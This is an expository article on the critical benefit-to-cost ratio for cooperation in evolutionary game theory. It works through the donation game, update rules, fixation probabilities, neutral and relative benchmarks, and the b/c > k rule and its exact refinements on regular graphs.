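# The critical benefit-to-cost ratio in evolutionary game theory: what it measures and how it is compared across models

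## The game, the network and the definition of the ratio

Evolutionary game theory studies how behaviours spread through a population when the success of each depends on what others do. One of its oldest problems is explaining cooperation. An individual that incurs a cost to help another is worse off than one that accepts help and gives none, so natural selection should remove helpers, yet organisms from microbes to humans cooperate. Population structure partly explains this, because helpers tend to have other helpers as neighbours when individuals meet and compete with only a few others.

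The critical benefit-to-cost ratio measures how much a given structure helps cooperation. If an act of help costs the giver c and is worth b to the receiver, the critical ratio, (b/c)*, is the value that b/c must exceed before weak natural selection raises a cooperator's chance of taking over the whole population. A low positive value means that even modestly useful help can spread. In the best-known result, which applies to large networks under one particular model of reproduction, the critical ratio is close to k, the number of neighbours each individual has. Researchers use the ratio to rank networks, and sometimes whole models, by how well they support cooperation. Whether these rankings are sound depends on how the ratio is calculated.

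### The donation game

In the donation game a cooperator pays c to give its partner b, and a defector pays and gives nothing. With b > c > 0 the payoffs are:

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Payoff to a cooperator | b − c | −c |
| Payoff to a defector | b | 0 |

Against a cooperating partner, a defector gets b and a cooperator gets b − c. Against a defecting partner, a defector gets 0 and a cooperator gets −c. Defecting yields c more in either case, so a player maximizing its own payoff defects in a single encounter. Two defectors each get 0, whereas two cooperators would each get b − c. These payoffs make the game a special case of the prisoner's dilemma.

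Individuals in the evolutionary models, however, inherit a strategy or copy it from someone else, rather than switching to whichever would give them the highest payoff. Chowdhury (2026), in *Protected domains and cooperative invasion on weighted networks*, concludes that which strategy gives an individual a higher payoff and which is more likely to take over a population are separate questions. Because neighbourhoods differ, a cooperator among cooperators can earn more than a defector among defectors.

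### One step of evolution under four rules

In these models, a population of N individuals occupies a graph, with one individual per site and lines joining those who interact. The smallest irregular case is three individuals in a row, where the middle one has two neighbours and each end has one. In this example, the left individual cooperates and the other two defect, with b = 4 and c = 1.

Everyone plays the donation game with each neighbour. The left cooperator helps the middle defector and gets nothing back, so its payoff is −1. The right defector gets 0. The middle defector receives 4 from one neighbour and 0 from the other, so its payoff is 4 if the modeller accumulates payoffs (sums them over interactions) and 2 if the modeller averages them. This choice can change the critical ratio on an irregular graph, but not on a regular graph, where everyone has the same number of neighbours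 and the choice only rescales all payoffs by a common factor.

Payoff affects reproduction through fecundity, an individual's weight in the competition to reproduce. Fecundity is usually set to 1 + δ × payoff, where δ is the selection intensity. At δ = 0 every fecundity is 1 and strategy has no effect on reproduction. Some models instead use an exponential, e to the power δ × payoff, which is nearly equal to the linear form when δ is small. With the linear form, averaged payoffs and δ = 0.1 (a rather large value that makes the differences easy to see), the three fecundities are 0.9, 1.2 and 1.

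The update rule then determines which player is replaced and whose strategy takes over that position. Allen and Nowak (2014) describe the four standard update rules in *Games on graphs*.

Under death-birth updating, a random individual dies and one of its neighbours fills the empty place with offspring, with probability proportional to the neighbour's fecundity. If the middle individual dies, the left and right individuals compete, and the cooperator wins with probability 0.9/1.9, or about 47%. If an individual at either end dies, the middle individual fills the place because it is the only neighbour.

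Under birth-death updating, a parent is first chosen from the whole population with probability proportional to its fecundity, and its offspring then replaces a random neighbour. The cooperator reproduces with probability 0.9/3.1, or 29%, and its offspring always replaces the middle defector. The middle defector reproduces with probability 39%, and half the time its offspring replaces the cooperator.

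Imitation updating resembles death-birth updating, except that the randomly chosen individual can keep its own strategy instead of copying a neighbor's. If the middle individual is chosen, it keeps its strategy with probability 1.2/3.1 and copies the left cooperator with probability 0.9/3.1.

Under pairwise comparison, a random individual looks at only one random neighbour. If the middle individual looks left, it copies the cooperator with probability 0.9/(0.9 + 1.2), or 43%. Other versions use a different increasing function of the payoff difference. *Imitation dynamics on networks with incomplete information* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) treats death-birth, imitation and pairwise comparison as one family. In all three, a single individual revises its strategy, but the rules differ in how much it knows about its neighbours and how much weight it gives to its own payoff.

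From the same starting position, one step has these outcomes, with the values for δ = 0 in brackets:

| Update rule | Cooperation spreads to the middle | Cooperation disappears |
|---|---|---|
| Death-birth | 15.8% (16.7%) | 33.3% (33.3%) |
| Birth-death | 29.0% (33.3%) | 19.4% (16.7%) |
| Imitation | 9.7% (11.1%) | 19.0% (16.7%) |
| Pairwise comparison | 7.1% (8.3%) | 19.0% (16.7%) |

The bracketed figures differ even when payoffs have no effect, because the update rule determines both how payoffs matter and how lineages move around the graph by chance alone.

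### Fixation and neutral drift

None of these rules brings back a strategy that has vanished, so the population eventually becomes all cooperators or all defectors and stays that way. The fixation probability is the chance that a newly introduced type eventually takes over the whole population. It is written ρ_C for a cooperator among defectors and ρ_D for a defector among cooperators.

The baseline is neutral drift, the case δ = 0. Each of the N original individuals starts a lineage, which includes its offspring and those who imitate its strategy. These lineages die out one by one until only one remains. The N probabilities of starting the surviving lineage add up to 1, so their average is 1/N. A neutral mutant at a random site therefore has fixation probability 1/N on any graph. Maciejewski (2013), in *Reproductive Value in Graph-structured Populations*, derived this for birth-death and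 death-birth updating, and Brewster, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Mixed updating in structured populations*, proved it for any random mixture of the two.

The neutral chance of fixation for a mutant at a chosen site is that site's reproductive value, the probability that the individual there becomes the ancestor of everyone. This is generally not 1/N. Maciejewski found that reproductive value is proportional to a site's degree (its number of neighbours) under death-birth updating, and to the inverse of the degree under birth-death updating. In the row of three, the middle site therefore has a reproductive value of 1/2 and each end 1/4 under death-birth updating, while under birth-death updating the middle has 1/5 and each end 2/5.

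Under death-birth updating, all three individuals die equally often, but the middle one has an advantage because it fills the place whenever either end falls vacant. Under birth-death updating, it has a disadvantage because all three reproduce equally often and the offspring of both ends replace the middle one. In a wheel of nine sites, with one hub joined to eight others around the rim, a neutral mutant at the hub takes over with probability 1/4 under death-birth updating and 3/67, or about 4%, under birth-death updating. If each step is equally likely to follow either rule, the two biases cancel, and Brewster and colleagues showed that a neutral mutant at any site on any graph of N sites then takes over with probability 1/N.

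The comparison ρ_C > 1/N is a fair test for a cooperator at a random site, but not for one at a known site of an irregular graph. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2013) pointed out in *Evolution of Cooperation in a Heterogeneous Graph* that, under death-birth updating, a well-connected mutant has a fixation probability above 1/N even without selection.

A model also has to specify where new types appear. Under uniform introduction, a mutant is equally likely to appear at any site. Under temperature initialization, mutations arise in newborn offspring, so a mutant appears at a site in proportion to how often that site receives offspring. The two schemes coincide under death-birth updating, because every site falls vacant equally often, but they can differ under birth-death updating. For example, with birth-death updating on the row of three, newborns land in the middle two-thirds of the time, and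 the middle has the lowest reproductive value. The neutral fixation probability of a newborn mutant is therefore 2/3 × 1/5 + 1/3 × 2/5 = 4/15, which is less than the 1/3 under uniform introduction.

### From fixation probability to critical ratio

Weak selection is the limit in which δ is close to zero, so that payoffs alter reproduction only slightly. This condition is more restrictive on irregular graphs with accumulated payoffs, because even the best-connected individual's payoff must stay small compared with the baseline fecundity of 1. Theorists accept the restriction because it makes the analysis tractable. Allen, Lippner and colleagues (2016) recall in *Evolutionary dynamics on any population structure* that, at arbitrary selection intensity, no efficient general method can exist for deciding which strategy a graph favours unless P = NP (every problem whose solutions are easy to check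 is also easy to solve).

Under weak selection the fixation probability of a uniformly placed cooperator has a simple form:

ρ_C = 1/N + δ(bB − cC) + terms of order δ² and smaller

The coefficients B and C depend on the graph, the update rule, the payoff convention and the way mutants appear, but not on b, c or δ. Every payoff in the donation game is some multiple of b minus some multiple of c, and when δ is small, each reproduction probability shifts in proportion to payoffs. These shifts also alter the later course of events, but the effect of payoffs on an already altered course is of order δ² and can be ignored. The first-order effect of selection is therefore the sum of the shifts along histories that follow neutral drift, with B and C collecting the contributions of benefits and costs, respectively. McAvoy and Allen (2019), in *Fixation probabilities in evolutionary dynamics under weak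 selection*, proved an expansion of this kind for a broad class of models, with coefficients derived from how long pairs of individuals hold different strategies under neutral drift. The same two-term form appears in recent extensions such as *Social comparison shapes the evolution of cooperation in structured populations* (2026).

Selection raises ρ_C above its neutral value when bB > cC. The point of balance defines the critical ratio:

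(b/c)* = C/B

The critical ratio does not depend on the baseline 1/N, on δ, or on the overall size of the two coefficients, since doubling both leaves their quotient unchanged. For the donation game, with cooperators and defectors introduced in the same way, the first-order effect on ρ_D is equal and opposite to that on ρ_C. Chowdhury derives this for birth-death updating. The test ρ_C > ρ_D then gives the same critical ratio as the test against neutrality.

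A triangle, in which each of three individuals neighbours the other two, can be worked out by hand. Under death-birth updating with averaged payoffs, a lone cooperator earns −c and each defector earns b/2. The cooperator dies with probability 1/3, which ends cooperation. With probability 2/3 a defector dies, and the cooperator's offspring takes the vacant place with a probability of about ½(1 − ε), where ε = δ(c/2 + b/4). When there are two cooperators, each earns b/2 − c and the defector earns b. The defector dies with probability 1/3, which completes the cooperators' takeover. Otherwise a cooperator dies, and the defector's offspring takes the vacant place with a probability of about ½(1 + ε).

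At both stages, then, a step back is 1 + ε times as likely as a step forward, to first order. For a process that moves one step at a time, the chance of reaching three cooperators from one is

ρ_C = 1 / [1 + (1 + ε) + (1 + ε)²] ≈ 1/3 − ε/3 = 1/3 − δ(b/12 + c/6)

So B = −1/12, C = 1/6 and the critical ratio is −2. The benefit term is negative because everyone a cooperator can help also competes directly with it for the next vacant place.

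Removing one link turns the triangle into the row of three and eliminates the benefit term from the fixation probability. The only contests are between the two ends, over the middle site. Both ends have the middle individual as their sole partner, so they always receive the same benefit and b cancels from the comparison. The cost remains, so the fixation probability is 1/3 − δc/9.

Add a fourth individual to the end of the row and cooperation finally has a chance. When the second site falls vacant, the first and third individuals compete for it, and the third may be getting help from the fourth, whom the first cannot reach. Solving this case gives 1/4 + δ(b − 4c)/21. Under death-birth updating with averaged payoffs, the three populations compare as follows:

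| Population | B | C | Critical ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triangle | −1/12 | 1/6 | −2 |
| Row of three | 0 | 1/9 | infinite |
| Row of four | 1/21 | 4/21 | 4 |

### What the sign means

When the critical ratio is positive, selection favours cooperation if the benefit-to-cost ratio exceeds it. In the row of four, the benefit must be more than four times the cost. The effect can be small even above this threshold. With b = 5, c = 1 and δ = 0.01, the fixation probability rises from 0.25 to about 0.2505. Allen and colleagues found that positive critical ratios under death-birth updating with averaged payoffs always exceed 1 but can be arbitrarily close to it. When the critical ratio is near 1, selection can favour almost any help whose benefit exceeds its cost.

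An infinite ratio means that B is zero. The benefit then has no first-order effect on the outcome, however large it is, and the cost puts the cooperator at a disadvantage.

The critical ratio is negative when B is negative. Raising b then hurts the cooperator, so no positive benefit is large enough for selection to favour cooperation. The condition bB > cC can still hold if b is negative, which describes an individual that pays a cost to harm its partner. Biologists call this spite. On the triangle, selection favours a spiteful type if b/c < −2, meaning that it inflicts more than two units of harm for each unit it pays. *Evolutionary dynamics on sequential temporal networks* (2021) describes a positive critical ratio as a lower bound on b/c for cooperation and a negative one as an upper bound on b/c for spite.

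Maciejewski showed that the bound can depend on where the spiteful individual starts, using the row of three under birth-death updating with accumulated payoffs. A mutant at an end has fixation probability 2/5 − δ(14c/25 + 6b/25), and one in the middle has 1/5 − δ(12c/25 + 14b/75). Selection favours spite at an end if b/c is below −7/3, and in the middle only if it is below −18/7. Averaging his two expressions over uniformly placed mutants gives a critical ratio of −2.4 for the population. Weighting them by where newborns land gives −57/23, or about −2.48. The graph, the game and the update rule are the same in both calculations, so the difference comes only from where mutants appear.

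Among negative ratios, those nearer zero make spite easier. Wang and colleagues give the ratio for pairwise comparison on a regular graph as 1 − N, so in a population of 100 a spiteful act must do more than 99 times as much harm as it costs. A lower ratio can therefore be better for cooperation only among positive values. A ratio of −2 is lower than a ratio of 4, but cooperation cannot gain in a population where the ratio is −2. As B falls through zero, the ratio rises to plus infinity and reappears at minus infinity, even though the population has changed only slightly, whereas the inverse, B/C, passes smoothly through zero.

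## Neutral drift as the benchmark and the rule that b/c must exceed k, 2004–2006

In 1992 Martin Nowak and Robert May put cooperators and defectors on a lattice and simulated individuals playing their neighbours, with the successful ones spreading into neighbouring sites. Depending on the payoffs, Allen and Nowak recall, one type took over or both persisted in fixed or shifting patterns. The first studies of cooperation on networks, such as this one, did not use fixation probabilities, and many later simulations judged a network by its final share of cooperators.

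That share depends on the strength of selection. Wang, Li and Szolnoki (2026) show this in *The mathematical journey of spatial reciprocity*, using a 100 × 100 lattice with death-birth updating. Two cooperators earn 1 each, a defector earns 1.7 from a cooperator, and all other payoffs are 0. At a selection intensity of 0.1, both types persist and their shares fluctuate around a steady level. At 0.01, the population behaves almost as it would under neutral drift and soon consists of only one type. A single run then ends with a share of 0 or 1, largely by luck, so only the average over many runs is informative. That average is the fixation probability from the chosen starting arrangement.

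Theorists who worked with equations usually assumed an infinite population in which everyone meets everyone. Chance then averages out, and a type becomes more common whenever it earns more than the average. In the donation game defectors always earn more, so cooperators disappear. The verdict is less obvious for tit-for-tat, a strategy for repeated games that cooperates in the first round and then copies the partner's previous move. Nowak, Sasaki and colleagues (2004), in *Emergence of cooperation and evolutionary stability in finite populations*, used an example in which each round pays 3 to each of two cooperators, 1 to each of two defectors, and 5 to a defector who meets a cooperator, who gets nothing. Over ten rounds the totals are:

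| | Partner plays tit-for-tat | Partner always defects |
|---|---|---|
| Payoff to tit-for-tat | 30 | 9 |
| Payoff to always defecting | 14 | 10 |

Tit-for-tat earns more than defection once it makes up more than 1/17 (about 6%) of the population. Below that frequency it earns less and declines. A single mutant in an infinite population is always below this invasion barrier, so on this theory reciprocity cannot spread unless many reciprocators appear together.

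### Fixation in a finite population

Nowak and colleagues studied the same contest in a population of N individuals. At each step, an individual reproduces with probability proportional to its fecundity, and its offspring replaces a random individual. This is the Moran process from population genetics. It has no network, since each individual plays all the others and its offspring can replace any of them.

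Suppose i individuals have type A and the rest have type B, with fecundities f_i and g_i. The number of As rises by one if an A reproduces and a B dies, and falls by one if a B reproduces and an A dies. There are equally many pairs of individuals for either event, so a step down is g_i/f_i times as likely as a step up. The fixation probability of a single A is then

ρ_A = 1 / [1 + g₁/f₁ + (g₁g₂)/(f₁f₂) + … + (g₁g₂…g_{N−1})/(f₁f₂…f_{N−1})]

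The triangle calculation used the same formula with N = 3. Without selection, every quotient is 1, so the bracket adds up to N and ρ_A is 1/N. Nowak and colleagues took this neutral value as the benchmark and said that selection favours A replacing B if ρ_A > 1/N.

By this test, selection can favour a single tit-for-tat player. In a population of 100 with the ten-round payoffs and δ = 0.0001, its fixation probability is about 0.0102, compared with 0.01 under drift. Tit-for-tat players earn less than defectors at first, but they earn more once there are eight of them, and under drift alone one lineage in eight reaches that number.

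The number of rounds tit-for-tat needs also depends on population size. Under weak selection, it needs an average of more than 10.5 rounds in a population of three, more than 6.75 in a population of four, and more than 3 in a very large one. Small populations require more rounds because helping a partner means helping a large share of one's competitors. If δ is held fixed while N grows, tit-for-tat eventually loses its advantage because selection against it while it is rare becomes too effective. Nowak and colleagues therefore found that intermediate population sizes were best for starting cooperation.

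They also proposed a stricter definition of evolutionary stability. In the classical theory, a strategy is stable if a rare alternative earns less. They argued that in a finite population, selection must also keep the alternative's fixation probability below 1/N. A strategy can meet the first requirement and fail the second, because an alternative that earns less when rare can still have a fixation probability of up to 1/2 in a large population under weak selection, provided it earns enough among its own kind.

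### The donation game without a network

For the donation game, the formula gives the critical ratio of a well-mixed population. With averaged payoffs, and i cooperators among N individuals, each cooperator has i − 1 cooperating partners out of N − 1 and each defector has i:

- payoff to a cooperator: b(i − 1)/(N − 1) − c
- payoff to a defector: bi/(N − 1)

The cooperator's payoff is lower than the defector's by c + b/(N − 1). The term c is the cost of helping. The term b/(N − 1) arises because a cooperator cannot help itself, so it has one fewer helper than a defector. Neither term depends on i.

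Under weak selection, each quotient g_i/f_i is therefore about 1 + ε, where ε = δ[c + b/(N − 1)], and the bracket in the formula becomes

1 + (1 + ε) + (1 + ε)² + … + (1 + ε)^(N−1) ≈ N + εN(N − 1)/2

Taking the reciprocal gives

ρ_C ≈ 1/N − ε(N − 1)/(2N) = 1/N − δ[c(N − 1) + b]/(2N)

So B = −1/(2N), C = (N − 1)/(2N), and the critical ratio is −(N − 1). A larger benefit slightly lowers the cooperator's fixation probability. With N = 100, c = 1 and δ = 0.001, it falls from about 0.0095 at b = 10 to about 0.0090 at b = 100.

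For N = 3, the critical ratio is −2 both in the Moran process and on the triangle under death-birth updating, but the effect on the fixation probability is twice as large in the Moran process. The effects differ because everyone in the Moran process competes to be the parent, whereas under death-birth updating the individual that dies cannot compete for its own place. McAvoy and Allen's result for regular graphs, applied to a graph in which all individuals are neighbours, shows that death-birth updating multiplies both B and C by (N − 2)/(N − 1). This common factor cancels, so the critical ratio is −(N − 1) under either procedure.

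### The neutral and relative benchmarks

The neutral benchmark compares a mutant's fixation probability with its value under neutral drift. The relative benchmark, ρ_C > ρ_D, compares the probability that a single cooperator takes over a population of defectors with the probability that a single defector takes over a population of cooperators. For games in general, the two benchmarks can give opposite results, and the well-mixed population shows why.

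Call the payoffs of a general game R for two cooperators, S for a cooperator who meets a defector, T for that defector, and P for two defectors. Let D_i be the cooperators' payoff minus the defectors' when there are i cooperators:

D_i = [R(i − 1) + S(N − i) − Ti − P(N − i − 1)] / (N − 1)

Under weak selection g_i/f_i is about 1 − δD_i. In the formula for the fixation probability, g₁/f₁ appears in all N − 1 terms after the initial 1, g₂/f₂ in N − 2 of them, and so on down to a single term for the last quotient. Hence

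ρ_C ≈ 1/N + (δ/N²)[(N − 1)D₁ + (N − 2)D₂ + … + D_{N−1}]

Payoffs count for more when cooperators are few. That is reasonable, since every successful lineage has to pass through the low numbers and many lineages never get beyond them. The average of i under these weights is (N + 1)/3. Because D_i changes by the same amount with each added cooperator, the whole sum has the same sign as D_i at that average. Cooperators therefore pass the neutral test if they would earn more than defectors when they made up about a third of the population. Written out, the condition is the one Nowak and colleagues derived:

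R(N − 2) + S(2N − 1) > T(N + 1) + P(2N − 4)

In a large population this becomes R + 2S > T + 2P. If each strategy does best against its own kind, there is an invasion barrier, and selection favours replacement when that barrier is below one third. This one-third law applies to weak selection in a large population, and *Fixation probabilities in populations under demographic fluctuations* notes that δ must go to zero before N becomes large. Consistent with this, tit-for-tat at a fixed δ loses its advantage in a large enough population, even though its barrier is only 6%.

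For the relative benchmark, the quotient ρ_C/ρ_D equals the product of all the f_i/g_i. Under weak selection this is about 1 + δ(D₁ + D₂ + … + D_{N−1}). Every state now has the same weight and the average of i is N/2. The condition for ρ_C > ρ_D is

R(N − 2) + SN > TN + P(N − 2)

or R + S > T + P in a large population. Nowak, Tarnita and Antal (2010), in *Evolutionary dynamics in structured populations*, identify the large-population condition with risk dominance, a concept from economics: a risk-dominant strategy earns more against a partner who is equally likely to play either strategy. It requires an invasion barrier below one half.

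A barrier between one third and one half therefore splits the verdicts. Suppose two people who hunt a stag together get 5 each, someone who hunts it alone gets nothing, and hunting hares always yields 2. Then R = 5, S = 0 and T = P = 2, and stag hunters earn more once they exceed 40% of the population. For N = 100 the two tests give:

| Benchmark | Left side of the condition | Right side | Do stag hunters pass? |
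|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral, ρ_C > 1/N | 490 | 594 | No |
| Relative, ρ_C > ρ_D | 490 | 396 | Yes |

With δ = 0.001, a single stag hunter takes over a population of hare hunters with a probability of about 0.0098, and a single hare hunter takes over a population of stag hunters with a probability of about 0.0094. Both probabilities are below the neutral value of 0.01, so selection opposes each type when it invades the other, and it opposes hare hunters more strongly. *Multiplayer social dilemmas in completely mixed populations and networks of mixing communities* calls this outcome bi-stability, and calls the opposite case, where both probabilities exceed the neutral value, instability.

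The two tests can also disagree in the opposite direction when neither type is stable against invasion by the other. With R = S = 2, T = 5 and P = 0, each type earns more than the other when it is rare. In a population of 100, a cooperator then passes the neutral test (594 > 505) but fails the relative test (396 < 500).

The neutral benchmark concerns the prospects of a single mutant, while the relative one concerns the long run, in which mutants keep appearing and the population switches back and forth. McAvoy and Allen show that when mutations are very rare, the population spends a fraction ρ_C/(ρ_C + ρ_D) of its time with everyone cooperating. For the stag hunt this is about 51%. In *Measures of success in a class of evolutionary models* (2012), Allen and Tarnita proved that when mutation is rare, comparing fixation probabilities leads to the same conclusion as comparing average frequencies.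 *Evolutionary Game Dynamics in Populations with Heterogeneous Structures* (2013) points out that the relative test assumes a mutant of either type is equally likely to appear in a population of the other. When the two types arise in different ways, McAvoy and Allen instead compare the fraction of time spent in each state with its value under drift.

The donation game avoids the split because D_i is the same in every state. Its payoffs are R = b − c, S = −c, T = b and P = 0, so switching from defection to cooperation lowers a player's payoff by c whatever the partner does. The average of D_i is therefore the same under any weights, whether they favour the early states or treat all states equally.

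A similar argument works on a network. When payoffs are averaged, turning every cooperator into a defector and vice versa changes each individual's payoff from u to (b − c) − u. The constant b − c is the same for everyone, so it has no first-order effect on who wins a contest, and the minus sign reverses every advantage. To first order, a defector among cooperators therefore gains as much as a cooperator among defectors loses, so the same critical ratio applies to both benchmarks. This agreement does not extend to stag hunts or other games.

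### The cycle

Ohtsuki, Hauert and colleagues (2006), in *A simple rule for the evolution of cooperation on graphs*, applied the finite-population test to networks. They used death-birth updating and accumulated payoffs, placed a single cooperator at a random site, and compared ρ_C and ρ_D with 1/N. Their simplest network was the cycle, a ring in which everyone has two neighbours.

On a cycle the descendants of one cooperator always form an unbroken block, and only its two edges can move. Around one edge of a large block, the payoffs are:

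| Second defector | Defector at the edge | Cooperator at the edge | Second cooperator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | b | b − 2c | 2b − 2c |

Under death-birth updating, the block grows if the edge defector dies and the edge cooperator fills the vacant place instead of the second defector. The edge cooperator's payoff minus the second defector's is b − 2c. The block shrinks if the edge cooperator dies and the edge defector fills the place instead of the second cooperator. The second cooperator's payoff minus the edge defector's is (2b − 2c) − b, which is also b − 2c. Selection therefore pushes the edge outwards if b/c > 2. These payoff comparisons change when only one cooperator or one defector is left, but those few stages have little effect in a large population.

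Imitation updating also includes the payoff of the individual revising its strategy in the comparison. An edge defector is more likely than under drift to adopt cooperation if the edge cooperator earns more than the average of the three individuals compared, that is, if b − 2c > (2b − 2c)/3. This gives b/c > 4, and the corresponding calculation for the edge cooperator gives the same threshold. Including the reviser's own payoff makes cooperation harder because an edge defector benefits from the cooperator next to it, which makes it more likely to keep its strategy.

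Under birth-death updating, the edge between cooperators and defectors moves when one of the two individuals beside it reproduces. The defector there earns 2c more than the cooperator, whatever the value of b.

### Pair approximation

With three or more neighbours per individual, a block of cooperators can break into pieces of many shapes, so a direct calculation is rarely possible. Ohtsuki and colleagues used pair approximation, a method from statistical physics and ecology that tracks pairs of neighbours instead of the whole arrangement. It requires only p, the frequency of cooperators, and q_C|C, the probability that a given neighbour of a cooperator also cooperates. The probability that a given neighbour of a defector cooperates, q_C|D, follows from these two because every cooperator–defector link can be counted from either end.

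When a defector dies, the method treats its k neighbours as independent draws, each a cooperator with probability q_C|D. It assigns them expected payoffs, also based on the pair probabilities, then calculates the probability that a cooperator fills the vacancy and the number of new cooperator pairs that would result. It handles the death of a cooperator in the same way. Combining the two cases gives the expected changes in p and q_C|C.

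The two quantities change at very different speeds. On average p moves only because of payoffs, so its rate of change is proportional to δ. The clustering of types changes even under neutral drift, because offspring settle next to their parents. When δ is small, clustering therefore settles down long before the frequency of cooperators has shifted noticeably. It settles where

q_C|C − q_C|D = 1/(k − 1)

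If each individual has four neighbours and half the population cooperates, then two thirds of a cooperator's neighbours cooperate, compared with one third of a defector's.

Now let a cooperator and a defector compete for a vacant site. Each has k − 1 other neighbours, and among these the cooperator has, on average, (k − 1) × 1/(k − 1) = 1 more cooperator than the defector has. With four neighbours and half the population cooperating, it has two where the defector has one. Whatever the two competitors received from the vacant site's previous occupant was the same for both and cancels. The cooperator thus gains b from its one extra helper and pays c for each of its k neighbours. It has the higher payoff if b − kc > 0, or

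b/c > k

An extra cooperating neighbour adds b to an individual's payoff regardless of how many neighbours it has, but the total cost of cooperating rises with each neighbour. Selection therefore favours cooperation at a lower b/c on sparse networks.

To get from a single contest to a fixation probability, Ohtsuki and colleagues treated p as a continuous quantity that fluctuates at random with a slight push from selection. For the donation game their solution reduces, in a large population, to

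ρ_C ≈ 1/N + δ(b − kc)/2

Therefore B = 1/2 and C = k/2, so the critical ratio is k. When b/c exceeds k, ρ_C is greater than 1/N and ρ_D is less than 1/N, as the argument about the two benchmarks implies.

For imitation updating, the same method gives b/c > k + 2, which agrees with the result for the cycle. Ohtsuki and colleagues explain the extra 2 by treating imitation as death-birth updating on a network in which everyone is also their own neighbour. Both ends of a link from a site to itself are at that site, so the link adds two to its number of connections. For birth-death updating, they found ρ_D > 1/N > ρ_C whenever b > c > 0, so selection never favours cooperation.

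They also solved the general game. Their conditions for death-birth updating give the one-third law when k is large, but a small k can change the result. For example, the stag hunt with payoffs 5, 0 and 2 fails the neutral test in a well-mixed population. On a large regular graph, it passes both tests if each individual has at most ten neighbours, but fails the neutral test with eleven or more.

The rule b/c > k resembles Hamilton's rule, which states that selection can favour helping relatives if b/c > 1/r, where r measures how closely the giver and the receiver are related. Ohtsuki and colleagues interpreted the number of neighbours as an inverse measure of social relatedness. They also compared their result with earlier work by van Baalen and Rand, whose model included empty sites and implied a threshold of k²/(k − 1) when individuals do not migrate. For k = 4, this is about 5.3 instead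 of 4. Van Baalen and Rand also asked only whether a few cooperators could begin to spread, whereas a fixation probability depends on the whole process up to the loss of the last defector.

### How well the rule fits

The derivation assumes weak selection, N much larger than k, the same number of neighbours for everyone, and a network without loops. It would be exact only on an infinite tree, where two neighbours of the same individual have no other connection. Wang, Li and Szolnoki conclude that pair approximation does not apply to networks with triangles, because it tracks only pairs. In public goods games, where whole groups pool their contributions, it misses an effect of triangles that exact methods detect. The objection is weaker for the donation game, because Allen and Nowak report that exact calculations later confirmed the rule for all large regular graphs, with or without triangles.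 *Hyperedge approximation for stochastic processes on higher-order networks* later extended the method from pairs to larger groups and recovered b/c > k for a donation game played in groups.

Apart from the approximation, the evidence for the rule in 2006 came from simulations by Ohtsuki and colleagues on five kinds of network: cycles, two-dimensional lattices, random regular graphs, random graphs in which the number of neighbours varies, and scale-free networks, in which a few individuals have very many neighbours. The populations had 100 or 500 members, with an average of 2 to 10 neighbours each, and δ was 0.01. Each run started with one cooperator at a random site and ended when one type disappeared. They estimated ρ_C from a million runs for each combination of network and benefit-to-cost ratio.

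So many runs were necessary because the effect is small. A million runs determine a probability near 0.01 to within about 0.0002, which is enough to see where the curve crosses the neutral value. The network was rebuilt after every thousand runs, so each estimate for the three random types is an average over a thousand different networks. The results therefore support the rule for kinds of network but don't measure how far an individual network might deviate from it.

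The curves crossed 1/N close to b/c = k, but generally slightly above it. Ohtsuki and colleagues concluded that b/c > k was necessary but not sufficient in a finite population. The fit was better with 500 individuals than with 100, as expected, since the derivation assumes N is much larger than k. For k = 10, exact formulas for regular graphs put the threshold at 12.25 when N = 100 and at about 10.4 when N = 500. In their simulations of imitation updating, with 100 individuals, the curves crossed 1/N similarly close to b/c = k + 2.

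The fit was poorest on random and scale-free networks with ten neighbours on average. The derivation assumes that everyone has the same number of neighbours, k, so it does not cover these networks, and Ohtsuki and colleagues replaced k with the average. They suspected that the wide spread in the number of neighbours caused the larger errors on scale-free networks.

When individuals differ greatly in how many neighbours they have, the average can be useless for predicting the threshold. In a star, one individual at the centre is linked to all the others, who have no other neighbours. The average number of neighbours in a large star is just under 2, so the rule would predict a threshold of about 2. But Nowak, Tarnita and Antal report that, under death-birth updating on a star of three or more individuals, the exact condition for cooperators to pass the relative test is R + S > T + P. In the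 donation game this means −2c > 0, which is never true. The row of three, whose critical ratio is infinite, is the smallest star. The row of four has an average of only 1.5 neighbours, but its critical ratio is 4.

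## Exact ratios on regular graphs and the effect of the update rule, 2007–2013

The rule b/c > k can fail when individuals have different numbers of neighbours. For regular graphs, exact results soon replaced pair approximation. These results also explain why cooperation can spread under death-birth updating but not under birth-death updating.

### From an approximation to a theorem

In 2007 Taylor, Day and Wild, in *Evolution of cooperation in a finite homogeneous graph*, derived the condition for death-birth updating under weak selection without assuming a large population. Selection favours cooperation if b(N/k − 2) > c(N − 2), so the critical ratio is

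(b/c)* = k(N − 2)/(N − 2k)

When N is much larger than k, the critical ratio is close to k. One published example has two rings of 18 individuals, with each individual also linked to one member of the other ring, so N = 36, k = 3 and the ratio is 3.4. With two rings of five, the ratio rises to 6.

The proof by Taylor and colleagues requires a graph symmetric enough that any two sites can be swapped, with other sites moved as necessary, without changing the graph. They call such graphs bi-transitive. Examples include cycles, complete graphs (in which everyone neighbours everyone else) and populations divided into equal islands.

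They checked the formula by simulating graphs of 6 to 20 individuals with three neighbours each, running 10,000 trials for each combination of population size and benefit-to-cost ratio. The predicted curve separated the cases where ρ_C was above 1/N from those where it was below. The cost was 0.1, a tenth of the baseline fecundity, so selection was not especially weak, but the prediction still held.

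Chen (2013), in *Sharp benefit-to-cost rules for the evolution of cooperation on regular graphs*, removed the symmetry requirement. Chen's proof covers every connected regular graph in which all links have equal weight, for both death-birth and imitation updating. It also gives the fixation probability itself, whereas the argument by Taylor and colleagues gives only the direction of selection. If n cooperators start at random sites, their probability of taking over under death-birth updating with averaged payoffs is

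n/N + δ × n(N − n)/(2N(N − 1)) × [b(N/k − 2) − c(N − 2)]

plus terms of order δ². Accumulated payoffs multiply the middle term by k. The square bracket does not contain n, so the threshold is the same whether one cooperator or many are present at the start. With n = 1 and averaged payoffs, B = (N/k − 2)/(2N) and C = (N − 2)/(2N).

N and k are the only features of the graph that affect the threshold. Two rings of six, joined like the rings of 18 above, form a highly symmetric graph with 12 sites and three neighbours per site. The Frucht graph also has 12 sites with three neighbours each, but no symmetry. The critical ratio is 5 on both graphs.

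Chen's result also shows how large a population must be for the simple rule to hold. If b/c is greater than k, cooperation is favoured on every k-regular graph above a certain size. For k = 4, the population must exceed 32 when b/c = 5 and 248 when b/c = 4.1.

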